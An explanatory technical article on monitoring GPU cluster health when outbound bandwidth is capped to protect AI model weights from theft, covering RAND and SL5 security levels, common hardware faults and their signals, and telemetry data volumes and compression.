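# Monitoring GPU Cluster Health When Outbound Data Is Restricted

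## What is cluster health telemetry, and why would anyone restrict it?

Telemetry is the stream of measurements and event records that machines automatically send about their own state. In an AI data centre, it covers temperatures, power draw, memory errors, network link faults and job crashes. Engineers rely on it to find failing parts early, because training a large model uses thousands of chips on one calculation, and a single bad chip can stall the rest. Much of the data goes outside the building to the chip maker, a cloud provider or staff on call at home. But the machines that send it also hold the trained AI models, and the same connection could carry out other data, including those models. Operators worried about theft therefore have a reason to restrict the connection, and must then decide how much health data to let through.

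The basic unit of a cluster is the GPU, a chip that does many simple calculations in parallel, with fast memory packed beside it. Several GPUs sit in one server, or node, along with ordinary processors, network cards, power supplies and cooling. NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed link, connects the GPUs directly to one another. Nodes are stacked in racks, which are cabinets with shared power, and a network of switches and cables connects the racks. A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with eight GPUs per node and eight nodes per rack, would have 12,500 nodes in 1,563 racks, the last one half full. Parts can fail at every layer, so there is something to measure at each.

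### From sensor to alert

A reading is one value of one metric at one moment, such as the temperature of one GPU at noon. A sensor in the chip measures it, and DCGM, NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager, collects it along with power, memory errors and most other GPU health metrics. NVIDIA's *Telemetry and Observability*, a guide to monitoring AI data centres, describes the next steps. A program called DCGM Exporter publishes the value in a form other software can read. A collector agent on every node bundles it with other readings, adds identifying details and forwards the bundle to a gateway. This central service filters, samples and transforms the data, then routes it to one or more stores. Kafka, a queueing system between the gateway and the stores, absorbs bursts from large clusters.

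The temperature ends up in Prometheus, a time-series database, which organizes values by when they were measured. A dashboard plots it as a point on a line, and an alerting rule messages an engineer if it stays above a threshold for too long. In NVIDIA's design, Prometheus keeps data for one to two weeks, while a slower, cheaper store keeps it for months or years for capacity planning and investigating old failures.

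The gateway is the most important part of this design for a cluster with confidential information to protect. It already filters and samples, so reducing data before sending it on is ordinary engineering, even without a security motive. The gateway can also feed several destinations at once, and a dashboard hosted by the chip maker, such as NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence, is technically just another destination.

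NVIDIA's guide leaves out a second route for telemetry, the baseboard management controller (BMC). This small, separate computer in each server monitors fans, power supplies and temperatures around the chassis. It keeps working when the main system crashes and DCGM and the node's collector agent stop reporting. Restricting the other route but not the BMC does little to limit telemetry.

Telemetry comes in four kinds, which behave differently when bandwidth is short. Metrics are numbers that arrive at regular intervals. Their volume depends on how many things the operator measures and how often, and it hardly changes when something breaks. Events are records that something happened, such as an XID error (a numbered fault report from NVIDIA's GPU driver) or an ECC error (a memory error found by error-correcting code). Events are few in a healthy cluster, but their number can rise sharply when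 the cluster is failing.

Logs are lines of text that programs write as they run. Nobody can predict their length, and a line can contain whatever the programmer chose to print, including file names and scraps of the data that the program was handling. Job records come from the scheduler, the software that assigns work to nodes, and list which job ran where, when it started and stopped, and whether it succeeded. They are small, but without them an engineer looking at a sick node cannot tell which training run it was holding up. (NVIDIA's own division is into metrics, logs and traces. Its logs include events, and a trace follows one request through several systems, which is of more use for running software than for spotting a dying GPU.)

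### Why the size of the weights matters

The operator wants to protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explains why they are such an attractive target. A thief gets the result of everything the developer spent on training data, algorithmic improvements, and computing. Computing alone reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model takes only modest computing power and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might work out from the weights. The developer cannot enforce its usage rules on the copy or monitor its use. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

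According to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, an Illinois law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require large frontier developers to protect their model weights against theft and tampering. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the federal government should treat the security of the leading labs as its own national security responsibility.

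The size of the weights helps the defender. An engineer can carry a model's architecture out in their head, but the weights of a frontier model already ran to terabytes when RAND was writing. A defender can draw a boundary around the machines that hold the weights and set an outbound limit, a cap on how many bytes per second may leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models produce, notes that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an adversary cannot steal more than 10 GB of anything, whatever the method of attack. The defender does not need to know about the stolen password or the undiscovered software flaw, but the cap must cover every way out, including a disk in somebody's pocket.

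People defend bandwidth limits on two grounds, which call for different levels of strictness. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends hardware limits on a data centre's outside connections that still allow model weights to be copied, for backups for instance, but slowly enough for someone to notice and stop an unauthorised transfer. This approach depends on detection. The stricter approach sets the limit so low that the weights cannot get out in any period that matters, even if nobody notices the attempt, but it leaves far less room for legitimate traffic such as telemetry.

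RAND interviewed 32 experts and reported a "heated debate" over limiting the output of systems with access to weights. Some thought it an extremely useful tool that would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought it ineffective and certain to severely harm legitimate use. At least one leading lab, Anthropic, already limits outbound traffic in this way, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

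A cap on bytes also protects only large things. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and design know-how behind AI systems, some of which can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A stream of health data far too small to carry a model could still carry some of that know-how.

### The SL5 standard

The term SL5 (Security Level 5) also comes from RAND's 2024 report, which sorted defences into five levels according to the attackers they could withstand. The fifth covers systems that could plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states, and RAND judged that nobody could yet build one. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit cross-industry group, has since tried to define requirements for SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) was published in March as a preliminary draft, version 0.1.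 It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It aims for frontier labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. SL5 is still a proposed target, and the draft is meant to give early warning of anything that takes years to build or buy.

The draft requires an air-gapped network, one with no connection to any outside network. Weight Enclaves inside it contain the systems that need direct access to the weights: training, inference, fine-tuning and the study of a model's internals. Each enclave sits in a single facility, has no network link to any other enclave, and runs only software that the lab has tested, approved and cryptographically signed. Researchers and less sensitive systems work in the rest of the air-gapped network.

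Hardware then caps the flow out of each enclave, and anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. The cap belongs in hardware because an attacker who has taken over a computer can change its software settings. RAND gives the simple example of a low-bandwidth cable. Thiergart and colleagues add traffic monitoring and searches for hidden messages, but they treat the cap as the backstop if everything else fails.

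The draft offers two ways to work within the limit. A lab can put systems that consume a lot of data inside the enclave, so that their traffic never reaches the boundary. Or it can process outputs inside and send only the result, for example by dropping a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, aggregating results, or extracting only the necessary information. The draft states that both approaches assume the weights are substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross. Where that isn't true, the lab needs other controls.

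The draft does not mention health telemetry or hardware monitoring. This does not mean it prohibits them, since this version covers only requirements with long lead times, and its advice on aggregating results would apply to temperatures as well as model outputs. But applying the draft to telemetry raises problems that it does not resolve.

One question is where the monitoring system should run. A large cluster sends a great deal of data to its time-series database, which is an argument for putting the database inside the enclave. But the database doesn't need to read the weights, and under the draft, systems that don't need direct access to the weights operate outside. Moving the monitoring system in would also bring the database, queue and dashboards into a space that is supposed to contain only the minimum necessary software, all of it vetted and signed. The likely compromise is a small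 program inside the enclave that condenses many readings into a short summary, with the larger tools outside. How well this works depends on how short the summary can be.

The lab's own engineers, working in the wider SL5 network, could read whatever data leaves the enclave under the cap. The chip maker's support staff could not, because an air gap separates that network from the rest of the world. On a plain reading, the air gap rules out even a one-way gateway, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction, so a lab that followed the draft to the letter would have no channel to its suppliers.

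### How small a cap might be

Thiergart and colleagues leave each organisation to set the cap according to the size of its model and the attackers it fears, and they list the specific thresholds among their open questions. RAND did give example caps, which can be applied to the illustrative cluster. Suppose the cluster holds one model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, for a total of 1 TB. That is at the small end for a frontier model, and it makes for a demanding test because smaller models need tighter caps.

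| RAND's example | Allowance for the 1 TB model | Average rate | One byte per GPU every |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: under 1% of the weights' size a year | 10 GB a year | 317 bytes per second | 5 minutes |
| SL4: 5% of the weights' size a year | 50 GB a year | 1,585 bytes per second | 1 minute |
| SL5: 50 GB a month, whatever the model's size | 600 GB a year | 19,000 bytes per second | 5 seconds |

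The three limits apply to different things. At SL3, the limit applies only to interfaces through which researchers run their own code on the weights. At SL4, it applies to all continuous connections between the protected machines and the outside, so a telemetry feed would have to share the allowance with the other connections. The SL5 figure, which looks generous beside the other two, is a ceiling on transfers out of a completely isolated network. Several people must review and approve each transfer, and RAND expected transfers to be rare, so a continuous, automatic feed of health data would not qualify at any speed. SL5 also includes all the controls of the lower levels, so the 5% limit still applies to any continuous connection.

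Even the percentages are too loose if they are based on the full size of the weights, because a thief doesn't need every byte. RAND pointed out that copies with only four bits per weight still perform decently, and that a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model might be dangerous by itself. It advised assuming that the effective size is at most a tenth of the real one. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) later supported this advice in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, finding that weights can be compressed more than tenfold and still be useful to a thief.

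With RAND's margin, the illustrative model counts as 100 GB, so the SL4 limit falls to 5 GB a year. That is about 159 bytes per second for the whole cluster, or one byte per GPU roughly every ten minutes. The fixed allowance of 50 GB a month would be enough to let half the model out every month.

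## What goes wrong in a GPU cluster, and which signals show it?

An operator who can send only one byte per GPU every ten minutes has to decide which faults to report. That depends on what breaks, how often, and how long the cluster can run before somebody has to act. Some faults stop a training job immediately and leave an error code, while others let it continue but slow it down or corrupt its results, often without any error.

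### How often training runs break

In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 GPUs for 54 days. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network link failures, recounts that the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and that hardware caused 78% of them.

Meta has since reported a lower interruption rate than Llama 3's, which works out at about 3.8 per 1,000 servers per day if each server held eight GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 2.3 in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. The GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused 22.9% of that job's 678 interruptions, and PCIe devices, the cards and drives attached to a server's internal connections, caused another 18%. Cooling and thermal faults caused only three, but much of the harm from heat comes from slowed jobs, which an interruption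 count misses.

At Meta's measured rate, the illustrative cluster of 12,500 nodes would have about 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues estimate 80 a day for 100,000 GPUs, or one every 18 minutes, so simply scaling up Meta's rate may badly understate the problem. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on software for communication between GPUs, quotes an estimate that network link failures alone would probably cause the first job failure in a cluster of that size within half an hour, even if each link lasted five years on average.

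Each interruption also wastes more GPU time in a larger cluster. A conventional job restarts on every GPU from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, and at 100,000 GPUs this took Meta up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, only 44% of the time would go to training. Meta raised this share to 80% by dividing the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, each training its own copy of the model, so that a failure stops only one group.

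Many interruptions need no repair. *Leto* (2026), a paper on fast recovery, cites evidence that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large ByteDance jobs and 73% in a 256-GPU study. These figures differ too much to support a general rule. Other failures are harder to fix. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, where many failures required the vendor's help. If those rates applied to nodes, the illustrative cluster would have 250 to 625 failures a month.

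The best public record of individual GPU errors comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois that mostly runs small research jobs. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports 14,821 critical errors on 448 A100 GPUs over 895 days, or one every 1.4 hours, and 1,821 on 608 newer H100 GPUs over 146 days, or one every 1.9 hours. But more than half of the A100 errors and 95% of the H100 errors came from the unit that manages memory addresses, and either failing hardware or a bug in a user's program can trigger those. Node availability is a steadier guide, at 99.4% for the A100 nodes and 99.3% for the H100 nodes. At 99.3%, the illustrative cluster would have nearly 90 nodes out of service at any moment.

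### Why one slow node holds up thousands

In each training step, every GPU processes its own share of the data, and then the GPUs combine their results before any of them starts the next step. The slowest GPU therefore determines how long each step takes. If one bad node makes every step 10% longer, the cluster loses about 9% of its output, which is equivalent to switching off more than 1,100 of its 12,500 nodes.

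A crashed node is easy to notice because the job halts, but a grey node passes its health checks and stays in the job while running slowly. According to *MCCL*, slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, and those from faulty hardware can last much longer.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of a 504-GPU training cluster by the infrastructure company Lablup, cites two production studies of how common slowdowns are. One found slow machines in 59% of large jobs, which took about 35% longer on average as a result. The other found slowdowns in 42.5% of jobs, but attributed them mostly to uneven division of work and pauses in the software, and less to hardware. A slow step is therefore weak evidence of a faulty node until someone compares the nodes with one another.

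Meta has automated the comparison. Its tool fetches a record of recent communication from each GPU every 5 to 20 seconds. If the job has hung, the tool works out which GPUs are waiting for which others and follows the chain to the one blocking the rest. If the job is only slow, the tool adds up the time each GPU spends in group communication. The GPU causing the delay has the lowest total because it arrives last and never has to wait.

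In a test with about 1,500 injected faults, the tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time. All of those faults caused hangs in jobs of a few hundred GPUs, so the result may not apply to slow nodes in a full-size cluster. The records take up to 1 MB per GPU, so one round of records from 100,000 GPUs could reach 100 GB. That is as much as the effective size of the illustrative model, so a tool like this has to run inside the boundary.

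### Memory errors, NVLink faults and other crashes

GPU memory can correct a single flipped bit, but not two in the same place. When two flip, the GPU tries to limit the damage by ending the program that was using the bad address, which the driver logs as XID 94. It also marks the faulty row of memory for replacement by a spare. This replacement, called row remapping, happens only at the next GPU reset. If the damage spreads beyond the one program, the driver logs XID 95 and the GPU needs a reset. If no spare rows remain, the driver logs XID 64, and engineers may have to replace the GPU.

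Every Delta job that hit one of these memory errors failed, though there were at most 20 such jobs. Cui and colleagues found one uncorrectable memory error per 88,768 GPU-hours on the H100s and one per 283,271 on the A100s, which have less than half as much memory. The H100 rate is based on only 24 errors. At that rate, the illustrative cluster would have one about every 53 minutes. Restarting the job takes minutes, but returning the node to service can take far longer. One Delta node was out for 19 hours while it waited for a reset.

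Unattended memory errors can also flood the logs. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the Delta study, describes an error that persisted for 17 days because no alarm prompted anyone to reset the GPU. The error produced over a million duplicate log entries. Forwarding every entry would have used up a narrow outbound channel, although a single message would have been enough to report the fault.

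The count of remapped rows can warn of failure more gradually. On Lablup's cluster, one GPU accumulated 254 remapped rows from correctable errors over 55 days, most of them in a late surge. The driver never logged an XID, but the server eventually stopped detecting the GPU and engineers replaced it. One case is not enough to reject NVIDIA's advice that operators can ignore correctable errors, but reporting a sudden rise in the count takes little data.

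How common NVLink errors are depends heavily on the hardware. Delta's A100s had 1,922 and its H100s had none. On Lablup's newer B200s, they were the most common kind of error, present in six of the ten GPU failures that Lablup could analyse in detail. On Delta, 43 of the 80 jobs that encountered an NVLink error failed. The others may have survived because they were not using the link at the time. Cui and colleagues found no hardware errors leading up to NVLink faults, so there was little warning.

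The A100s also had 3,857 errors in the GPU system processor, a small helper chip that takes over tasks from the driver, while the H100s had three. These errors usually left the GPU unusable until a reset. An operator who tuned a short list of alerts to one generation of GPU would have to redo the list for the next.

For faults like these, an engineer can identify both the problem and the remedy from a short number, the XID code. Lablup sorted the codes on its cluster by the action NVIDIA prescribes: restart the program after a contained memory error, reset the GPU after an NVLink error, and reboot the node when a GPU has dropped off the bus, the internal connection to the rest of the server. But in 11 of 21 failures, Lablup had no XID code to identify the node. In ByteDance's failure statistics, which Lablup reprints, 13% of failures are degraded PCIe connections, missing network adapters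 or faulty optical cables, none of which raises an XID.

### GPUs that vanish from the data

Sometimes the only sign of a dead GPU is that its readings stop. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026) examines seven incidents, five of them with complete records, in which GPUs had fallen off the bus at GWDG, a computing centre in Göttingen, Germany. Temperature, power and utilisation gave little or no consistent warning before some or all of the GPU's metrics disappeared.

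The monitoring software can make a missing GPU easy to overlook. The program that publishes GPU readings may keep responding after a GPU disappears, so the database records a successful collection with fewer readings. GWDG also checks each node's GPUs every 30 minutes, but in one June 2025 incident that check detected the problem many hours after the readings had disappeared.

Bidollahkhani and colleagues argue that missing data should itself count as a signal. Summaries computed inside the boundary can hide missing data. If a node reports only the average temperature of its GPUs, a dead GPU drops out of the average and the node still looks healthy. Including a count of the GPUs that reported would reveal the gap and add only a few bits to the outbound data.

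Five incidents on two nodes is a small sample, and readings were taken every ten minutes, so they could have missed a warning that lasted only a minute or two. The study also tested detectors that combined GPU readings with signs of trouble in the monitoring itself. The best one gave an average of 70 minutes' warning, compared with 20 minutes for the same method using GPU readings alone. But the events in that test were gradual temperature drifts, so it doesn't show whether the combined method gives earlier warning when a GPU vanishes suddenly.

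The same nodes tended to fail again. Two nodes had all five incidents, one with two in about a month and the other with three in ten months. Similarly, 3 of Lablup's 63 nodes accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a node out of a job. Each node's history is therefore worth recording, and it changes slowly enough to send rarely.

### Heat, power and lost network adapters

The faults that slow a job without stopping it are the subject of Liu, Patni and colleagues (2026), in *Guard*, which describes Amazon's system for finding grey nodes in clusters of thousands of GPUs. Overheating is a common cause. A GPU that gets too hot lowers its own clock speed to protect itself, which engineers call throttling. Liu and colleagues compared four GPUs at different temperatures:

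| GPU temperature | Clock speed |
|---|---|
| 50 °C | 1.93 GHz |
| 60 °C | 1.93 GHz |
| 69 °C | 1.78 GHz |
| 77 °C | 1.38 GHz |

The hottest GPU ran 28% slower than the coolest, but this slowdown doesn't count as an error. GPUs ran at the same speed at 50 °C and 60 °C, so knowing that a GPU had begun to throttle would help an engineer find slow nodes more than knowing its exact temperature.

Power faults are harder to spot because a faulty distribution unit or a worn cable can slow a GPU while its clock speed and utilisation look normal. Liu and colleagues found that nodes drawing 10–15% less power than the cluster average did noticeably less useful work, so low power draw on a busy GPU is a better warning sign than utilisation.

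Network adapters can fail without any alert. Each GPU in Amazon's clusters has its own adapter for traffic to other nodes. If one breaks, NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, reroutes that GPU's traffic through another adapter, typically the one belonging to the first GPU in the node. The job keeps running, but two GPUs now share one connection. In Amazon's example, each step took 8.7 seconds instead of 8.4, a loss of about 3%. On the illustrative cluster, one broken adapter would then have the same effect as losing more than 400 nodes. The failure shows up in the broken adapter's status and in doubled traffic on the adapter that takes over.

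Guard collects temperature, clock speed, power draw and network figures every 30 to 60 seconds. It compares each node with others running the same job, so a demanding phase of training that heats every GPU does not set off alarms. It flags a node only when several signals stay abnormal over consecutive periods. The node then leaves the pool of healthy machines for one to two hours of tests under a realistic load. These tests catch faults that standard checks miss because those checks are short and the rerouting hides a broken adapter from them.

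In a test with 1,000 healthy and 1,000 grey samples, Amazon's classification wrongly flagged 12.4% of the healthy ones and missed 7.8% of the grey ones. If 1% of the illustrative cluster's nodes were grey, a classification with those error rates would flag about 115 of the 125 grey nodes, along with more than 1,500 healthy ones. Most of the raw flags an engineer outside received would be false alarms, and the follow-up tests that sort them out have to run on site.

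Amazon reports that run-to-run variance in step time fell from 20% to 1%, and the average step time from 17 seconds to 10. The mean time to failure rose from 6.6 hours with standard tests alone to 16.7 hours with the full system. These figures come from a production cluster over several months, so other changes may have contributed. The cluster used only 5% of its theoretical computing power before and 17% after, while *The Ghost in the Datacenter* gives 55% for ByteDance's MegaScale system, which trained a different kind of model. A better-run cluster would probably gain less.

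Some slowdowns don't come from any single node. When Lablup and its partners first started a 60-node job, loading the data took more than eight hours instead of a few minutes, though each node's storage traffic looked normal. The cause was many small, scattered reads from all the nodes at once. Engineers found it only after lining up application, scheduler, network and storage records on one timeline, and they cut the loading time to under eight minutes. Per-node health scores alone would have shown all 60 nodes as healthy.

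### Wrong results with no error

A damaged chip can also produce wrong numbers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of such faults, notes that Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to them, and that Google estimated one every week or two during Gemini training.

Salpekar and colleagues attribute 37 interruptions, 5.5% of their total, to corruption and other numerical problems. They traced all 37 to seven servers, but each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The engineers used the position of those parameters in the model to find the server that held them. Meta also built a test that runs identical training on different servers and compares the results, since a healthy server should produce exactly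 the same numbers every time.

This kind of fault shows up in the training itself, not in temperatures or error counts. One sign is a sudden rise in the loss, the measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. ByteDance's ByteRobust system looks for fivefold spikes in the loss or in the size of the model's updates. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* points out that by the time a spike appears, the fault has already damaged the training. These numbers are also awkward to send to an outsider, because they describe the model's progress as well as the machines' health.

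### How much warning the readings give

Repairs are cheaper if engineers can plan them. Lablup looked for early signs of failure in 751 metrics around ten GPU failures and found none that worked across fault types. The strongest signal differed even between two NVLink failures on the same node. The result is tentative because it covers only ten failures, but it is evidence against judging each GPU's health by a single number such as temperature.

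In *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe Falcon, a fault prediction system from Nankai University and ByteDance. They trained it on 54 monitoring fields read every minute, including power, temperature, link traffic, XID events and memory errors. Falcon compares each GPU with the others on the same machine running the same task, which helps to separate a failing card from a heavy workload. A separate model for each of four faults estimates the chance that engineers will open a repair ticket for that fault within six hours.

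Alerting on each minute's raw estimate would produce many false alarms, so Falcon applies two further rules. The persistence rule raises an alert only if a set number of the latest estimates are above the threshold, which filters out brief spikes. The cooldown rule then suppresses further alerts about the same fault on the same GPU for a set period, so one lasting problem doesn't produce dozens of alerts. Sun and colleagues counted an alert as correct if it came within the 48 hours before a ticket, the period in which ByteDance's operators can still move work elsewhere and arrange a repair.

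The results below come from 313 GPUs. Precision is the share of Falcon's alerts that were correct, recall is the share of failures it caught, and F1 combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1. The median warning time includes only the failures it caught.

| Fault | Precision | Recall | F1 | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature | 0.632 | 0.800 | 0.706 | 23 hours |
| Row remapping failure | 0.611 | 0.423 | 0.500 | 22 hours |
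| Too many uncorrected memory errors | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.444 | 17 hours |
| Unknown power error | 0.219 | 0.700 | 0.333 | 36 hours |

Falcon beat the four methods that Sun and colleagues compared it with, but only its temperature result is strong. Nearly four in five of its power alerts were false. It missed two thirds of the uncorrected-memory failures, though judging by the published figures, the test contained only six of them. For remapping failures, a simpler neural network scored almost the same F1, 0.495. That network caught 88.5% of the failures, but it raised many more false alarms and gave under three hours' warning.

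The persistence rule involves a similar tradeoff. Without it, Falcon would have detected 69% of remapping failures instead of 42%, but precision would have fallen from 0.611 to 0.290. Removing the cooldown lowered F1 for all four faults, including a drop from 0.706 to 0.167 for high temperature.

ByteDance then ran a version of Falcon for remapping failures, tuned to avoid false alarms, on more than 10,000 GPUs for a month. It raised 50 alerts, and engineers confirmed 40 of them, a precision of 0.800. ByteDance keeps the total number of remapping failures confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many the system missed. At the same alert rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce at most about 500 alerts a month. Sending those alerts out of the cluster would take very little data, but Falcon had to read dozens of values from each GPU every minute to produce its alerts.

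### How fast each fault needs a response

A stalled job wastes about 1,700 GPU-hours a minute on the illustrative cluster, so finding the cause should take seconds, and replacing a node and restarting should take minutes. Lablup's automatic system retried about every 11 minutes, and its median downtime was 1.9 hours, compared with 3.3 hours with manual recovery.

Amazon's policy is a reasonable guide for slowdowns. If a node slows the job by 20% or more, Guard restarts the job at once with a replacement. If the slowdown is around 10%, Guard waits for the next checkpoint. Lablup's cluster usually saved a checkpoint about every two and a quarter hours, which would make the average wait a little over an hour. If the node has no measurable effect on the job's speed, it stays in the job under closer watch. Predicted failures can wait a day or two.

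Software running on site has to handle the faults in the upper rows of this table, because nobody outside the building could respond within seconds and few could respond within minutes.

| Fault | Signal | Effect on the job | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hung job | Records of communication between GPUs | Stops | Seconds |
| GPU off the bus | XID 79 or missing readings | Stops | Seconds |
| Uncorrectable memory error | XID 48, 94 or 95 | Stops | Minutes to restart; hours to reset the GPU |
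| NVLink fault | XID 74, 145 or 149 | Often stops | Minutes |
| Severe slowdown (20% or more) | Step time, then clock speed, power and network figures | Slows | Minutes |
| Overheating or weak power supply, with a moderate slowdown | Temperature, clock speed, power draw | Slows | Hours |
| Lost network adapter | Adapter status, doubled traffic on another adapter | Slows by a few per cent | Hours |
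| Silent data corruption | Spikes in the loss, mismatched repeat runs | Spoils results | Hours to contain; days to trace |
| Predicted hardware failure | Falcon-style alert | None yet | One to two days |
| Rising count of remapped rows | Row remapping counter | None yet | Days |
| Node that keeps failing | History of exclusions and repairs | Repeated stops or slowdowns | Days |

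## How much telemetry does a cluster produce?

The signals for these faults differ enormously in size. An XID code is a short number that the driver records once. A temperature history grows by one reading per GPU per minute, or even per second, for as long as the cluster runs. For metrics, four numbers determine the volume:

bytes per second = devices × metrics × samples per second × bytes per reading

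Collecting 20 metrics from each of 1,000 GPUs once a minute produces 333 readings per second, or 667 bytes per second at two bytes per reading. An operator can rarely change the number of devices but can choose the number of metrics, the sampling rate and the bytes per reading. Prometheus' *Storage* guide gives much the same formula for planning disk space. To save space, it recommends collecting fewer metrics before sampling less often. Closely spaced readings compress well, so halving the sampling rate saves less than half the space.

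The formula doesn't work for events and logs, whose volume nobody can calculate in advance.

### Why a reading can take one byte or a hundred

An uncompressed reading takes 16 bytes, eight for the time and eight for the value. Most of that is predictable from the previous reading. *Gorilla* (Pelkonen, Franklin and colleagues, 2015) describes how Facebook used this to shrink its monitoring data to an average of 1.37 bytes per reading. Facebook was collecting about 12 million readings a second and wanted to keep the latest 26 hours in memory. At 16 bytes each, one day's readings would have needed 16 TB.

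Gorilla compresses times and values separately. For the times, it records only how much the interval between readings has changed. If a metric arrives every 60 seconds, the change is zero and takes one bit to store. If a reading comes a second late, the change takes nine bits.

Gorilla compares each value with the previous one, bit by bit. If they are identical, it again writes a single bit. Otherwise it writes only the stretch of bits that changed and where that stretch begins. When a value jumps from 12 to 24, only one of its 64 bits changes, and Gorilla needs 14 bits to record the new value. Readings from a GPU that stays at 61 °C and reports on schedule take two bits each.

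Hardware metrics suit this method. *Beringei*, Facebook's account of Gorilla's open-source successor, explains that most values differ little from their neighbours and that many metrics are whole numbers. Temperatures and error counts usually fit that description. Power draw on a busy GPU varies more, so it should compress less well. Prometheus reports an average of one to two bytes per stored reading, and the calculations below use two.

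That figure applies to stored data. The compression relies on long runs of readings from the same metric on the same device, so a reading sent alone cannot shrink nearly as much. Prometheus keeps at least the latest two hours in a log that takes significantly more space than its compressed files. It also uses a different format to forward readings to other systems, so an operator should measure the outgoing stream instead of assuming two bytes per reading.

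Text formats can undo the savings completely. JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs, labels every value. A typical record of one temperature might look like this:

`{"host":"node-00417","gpu":3,"metric":"temperature_c","time":1796428800,"value":61}`

That is 83 bytes, but if the receiver already knows which reading to expect, only the last two digits are new information. Real systems have similar overhead. *STREAM*, by Adamson, Osborne and colleagues, describes the message system that collects telemetry at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. In May 2023, hardware telemetry from the laboratory's Frontier supercomputer averaged 59,300 messages and 6.2 MB per second, or about 105 bytes per message. If each message held one reading, storing it in two bytes would cut the daily volume from 540 GB to about 10 GB.

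As a compromise, Adamson and colleagues recommend Avro, a binary format that stores field names in a shared description instead of repeating them in every message. The receiver needs a copy of that description to read the data.

### What Oak Ridge measured

Oak Ridge has published detailed figures for two generations of supercomputer. *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* (Shin, Oles and colleagues, 2021) covers the whole of 2020 on Summit, which had 4,626 nodes with six GPUs each. Every second, the BMC in each node sent about 100 power and temperature readings over a separate management network. The formula gives 462,600 readings per second (4,626 × 100), and Summit's monitoring system received about 460,000, with an average delay of 4.1 seconds. Because the BMCs collected the data, monitoring did not slow the scientific jobs.

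Shin, Oles and colleagues describe the compressed result as a 1 MB/s stream that took up 8.5 TB on disk over the year. Those figures don't agree, because a steady 1 MB/s would fill almost 32 TB in a year, while 8.5 TB averages only 0.27 MB/s. The stream uses about 2.2 bytes per reading and the archive about 0.6. The most likely explanation is that the archive compresses long runs of data at once, while a live stream can only compress what has just arrived. The 1 MB/s figure is safer for sizing an outbound channel.

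The same study gives the size of Summit's other records for the year, which makes it possible to compare readings with events on one machine:

| Summit data, 2020 | Rows | Size | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and temperature readings | 134 billion | 8.5 TB | 269,000 bytes/s |
| Job records for each node | 87 million | 14 GB | 443 bytes/s |
| Job scheduler history | 938,000 | 285 MB | 9 bytes/s |
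| Cooling and power plant readings | 2 million | 256 MB | 8 bytes/s |
| GPU XID errors | 256,000 | 50 MB | 1.6 bytes/s |

A year of XID errors from Summit's more than 27,000 GPUs took up only 50 MB, even though each error included about 195 bytes of text. The power and temperature data was 170,000 times larger. The job history was also small, but Summit ran 840,000 jobs a year, unlike a cluster that spends months on one training run.

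A yearly average hides bursts, however. At Summit's row size, the million duplicate entries from Delta's neglected memory error would have filled about 195 MB, so one faulty GPU would have written almost four times as much error data as all of Summit's GPUs did in a year. The error log stays small only if software close to the GPU removes the duplicates.

Shin, Osborne and colleagues, in *Navigating Exascale Operational Data Analytics*, give a later and broader picture. Oak Ridge's central system was taking in 4.2 to 4.5 TB a day from across the computing centre, which it then refined in stages into much smaller datasets. The raw data came from these sources:

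| Source | Volume per day |
|---|---|
| Storage system | 3.3 TB |
| Power and temperature of compute nodes | 537 GB |
| Interconnect (the network between nodes) | 32 GB |
| System logs and events | 8.6 GB |
| Storage activity seen from compute nodes | 2 GB |
| User and project records | 350 MB |
| Job manager | 11 MB |
| Cooling and power plant | 2.5 MB |

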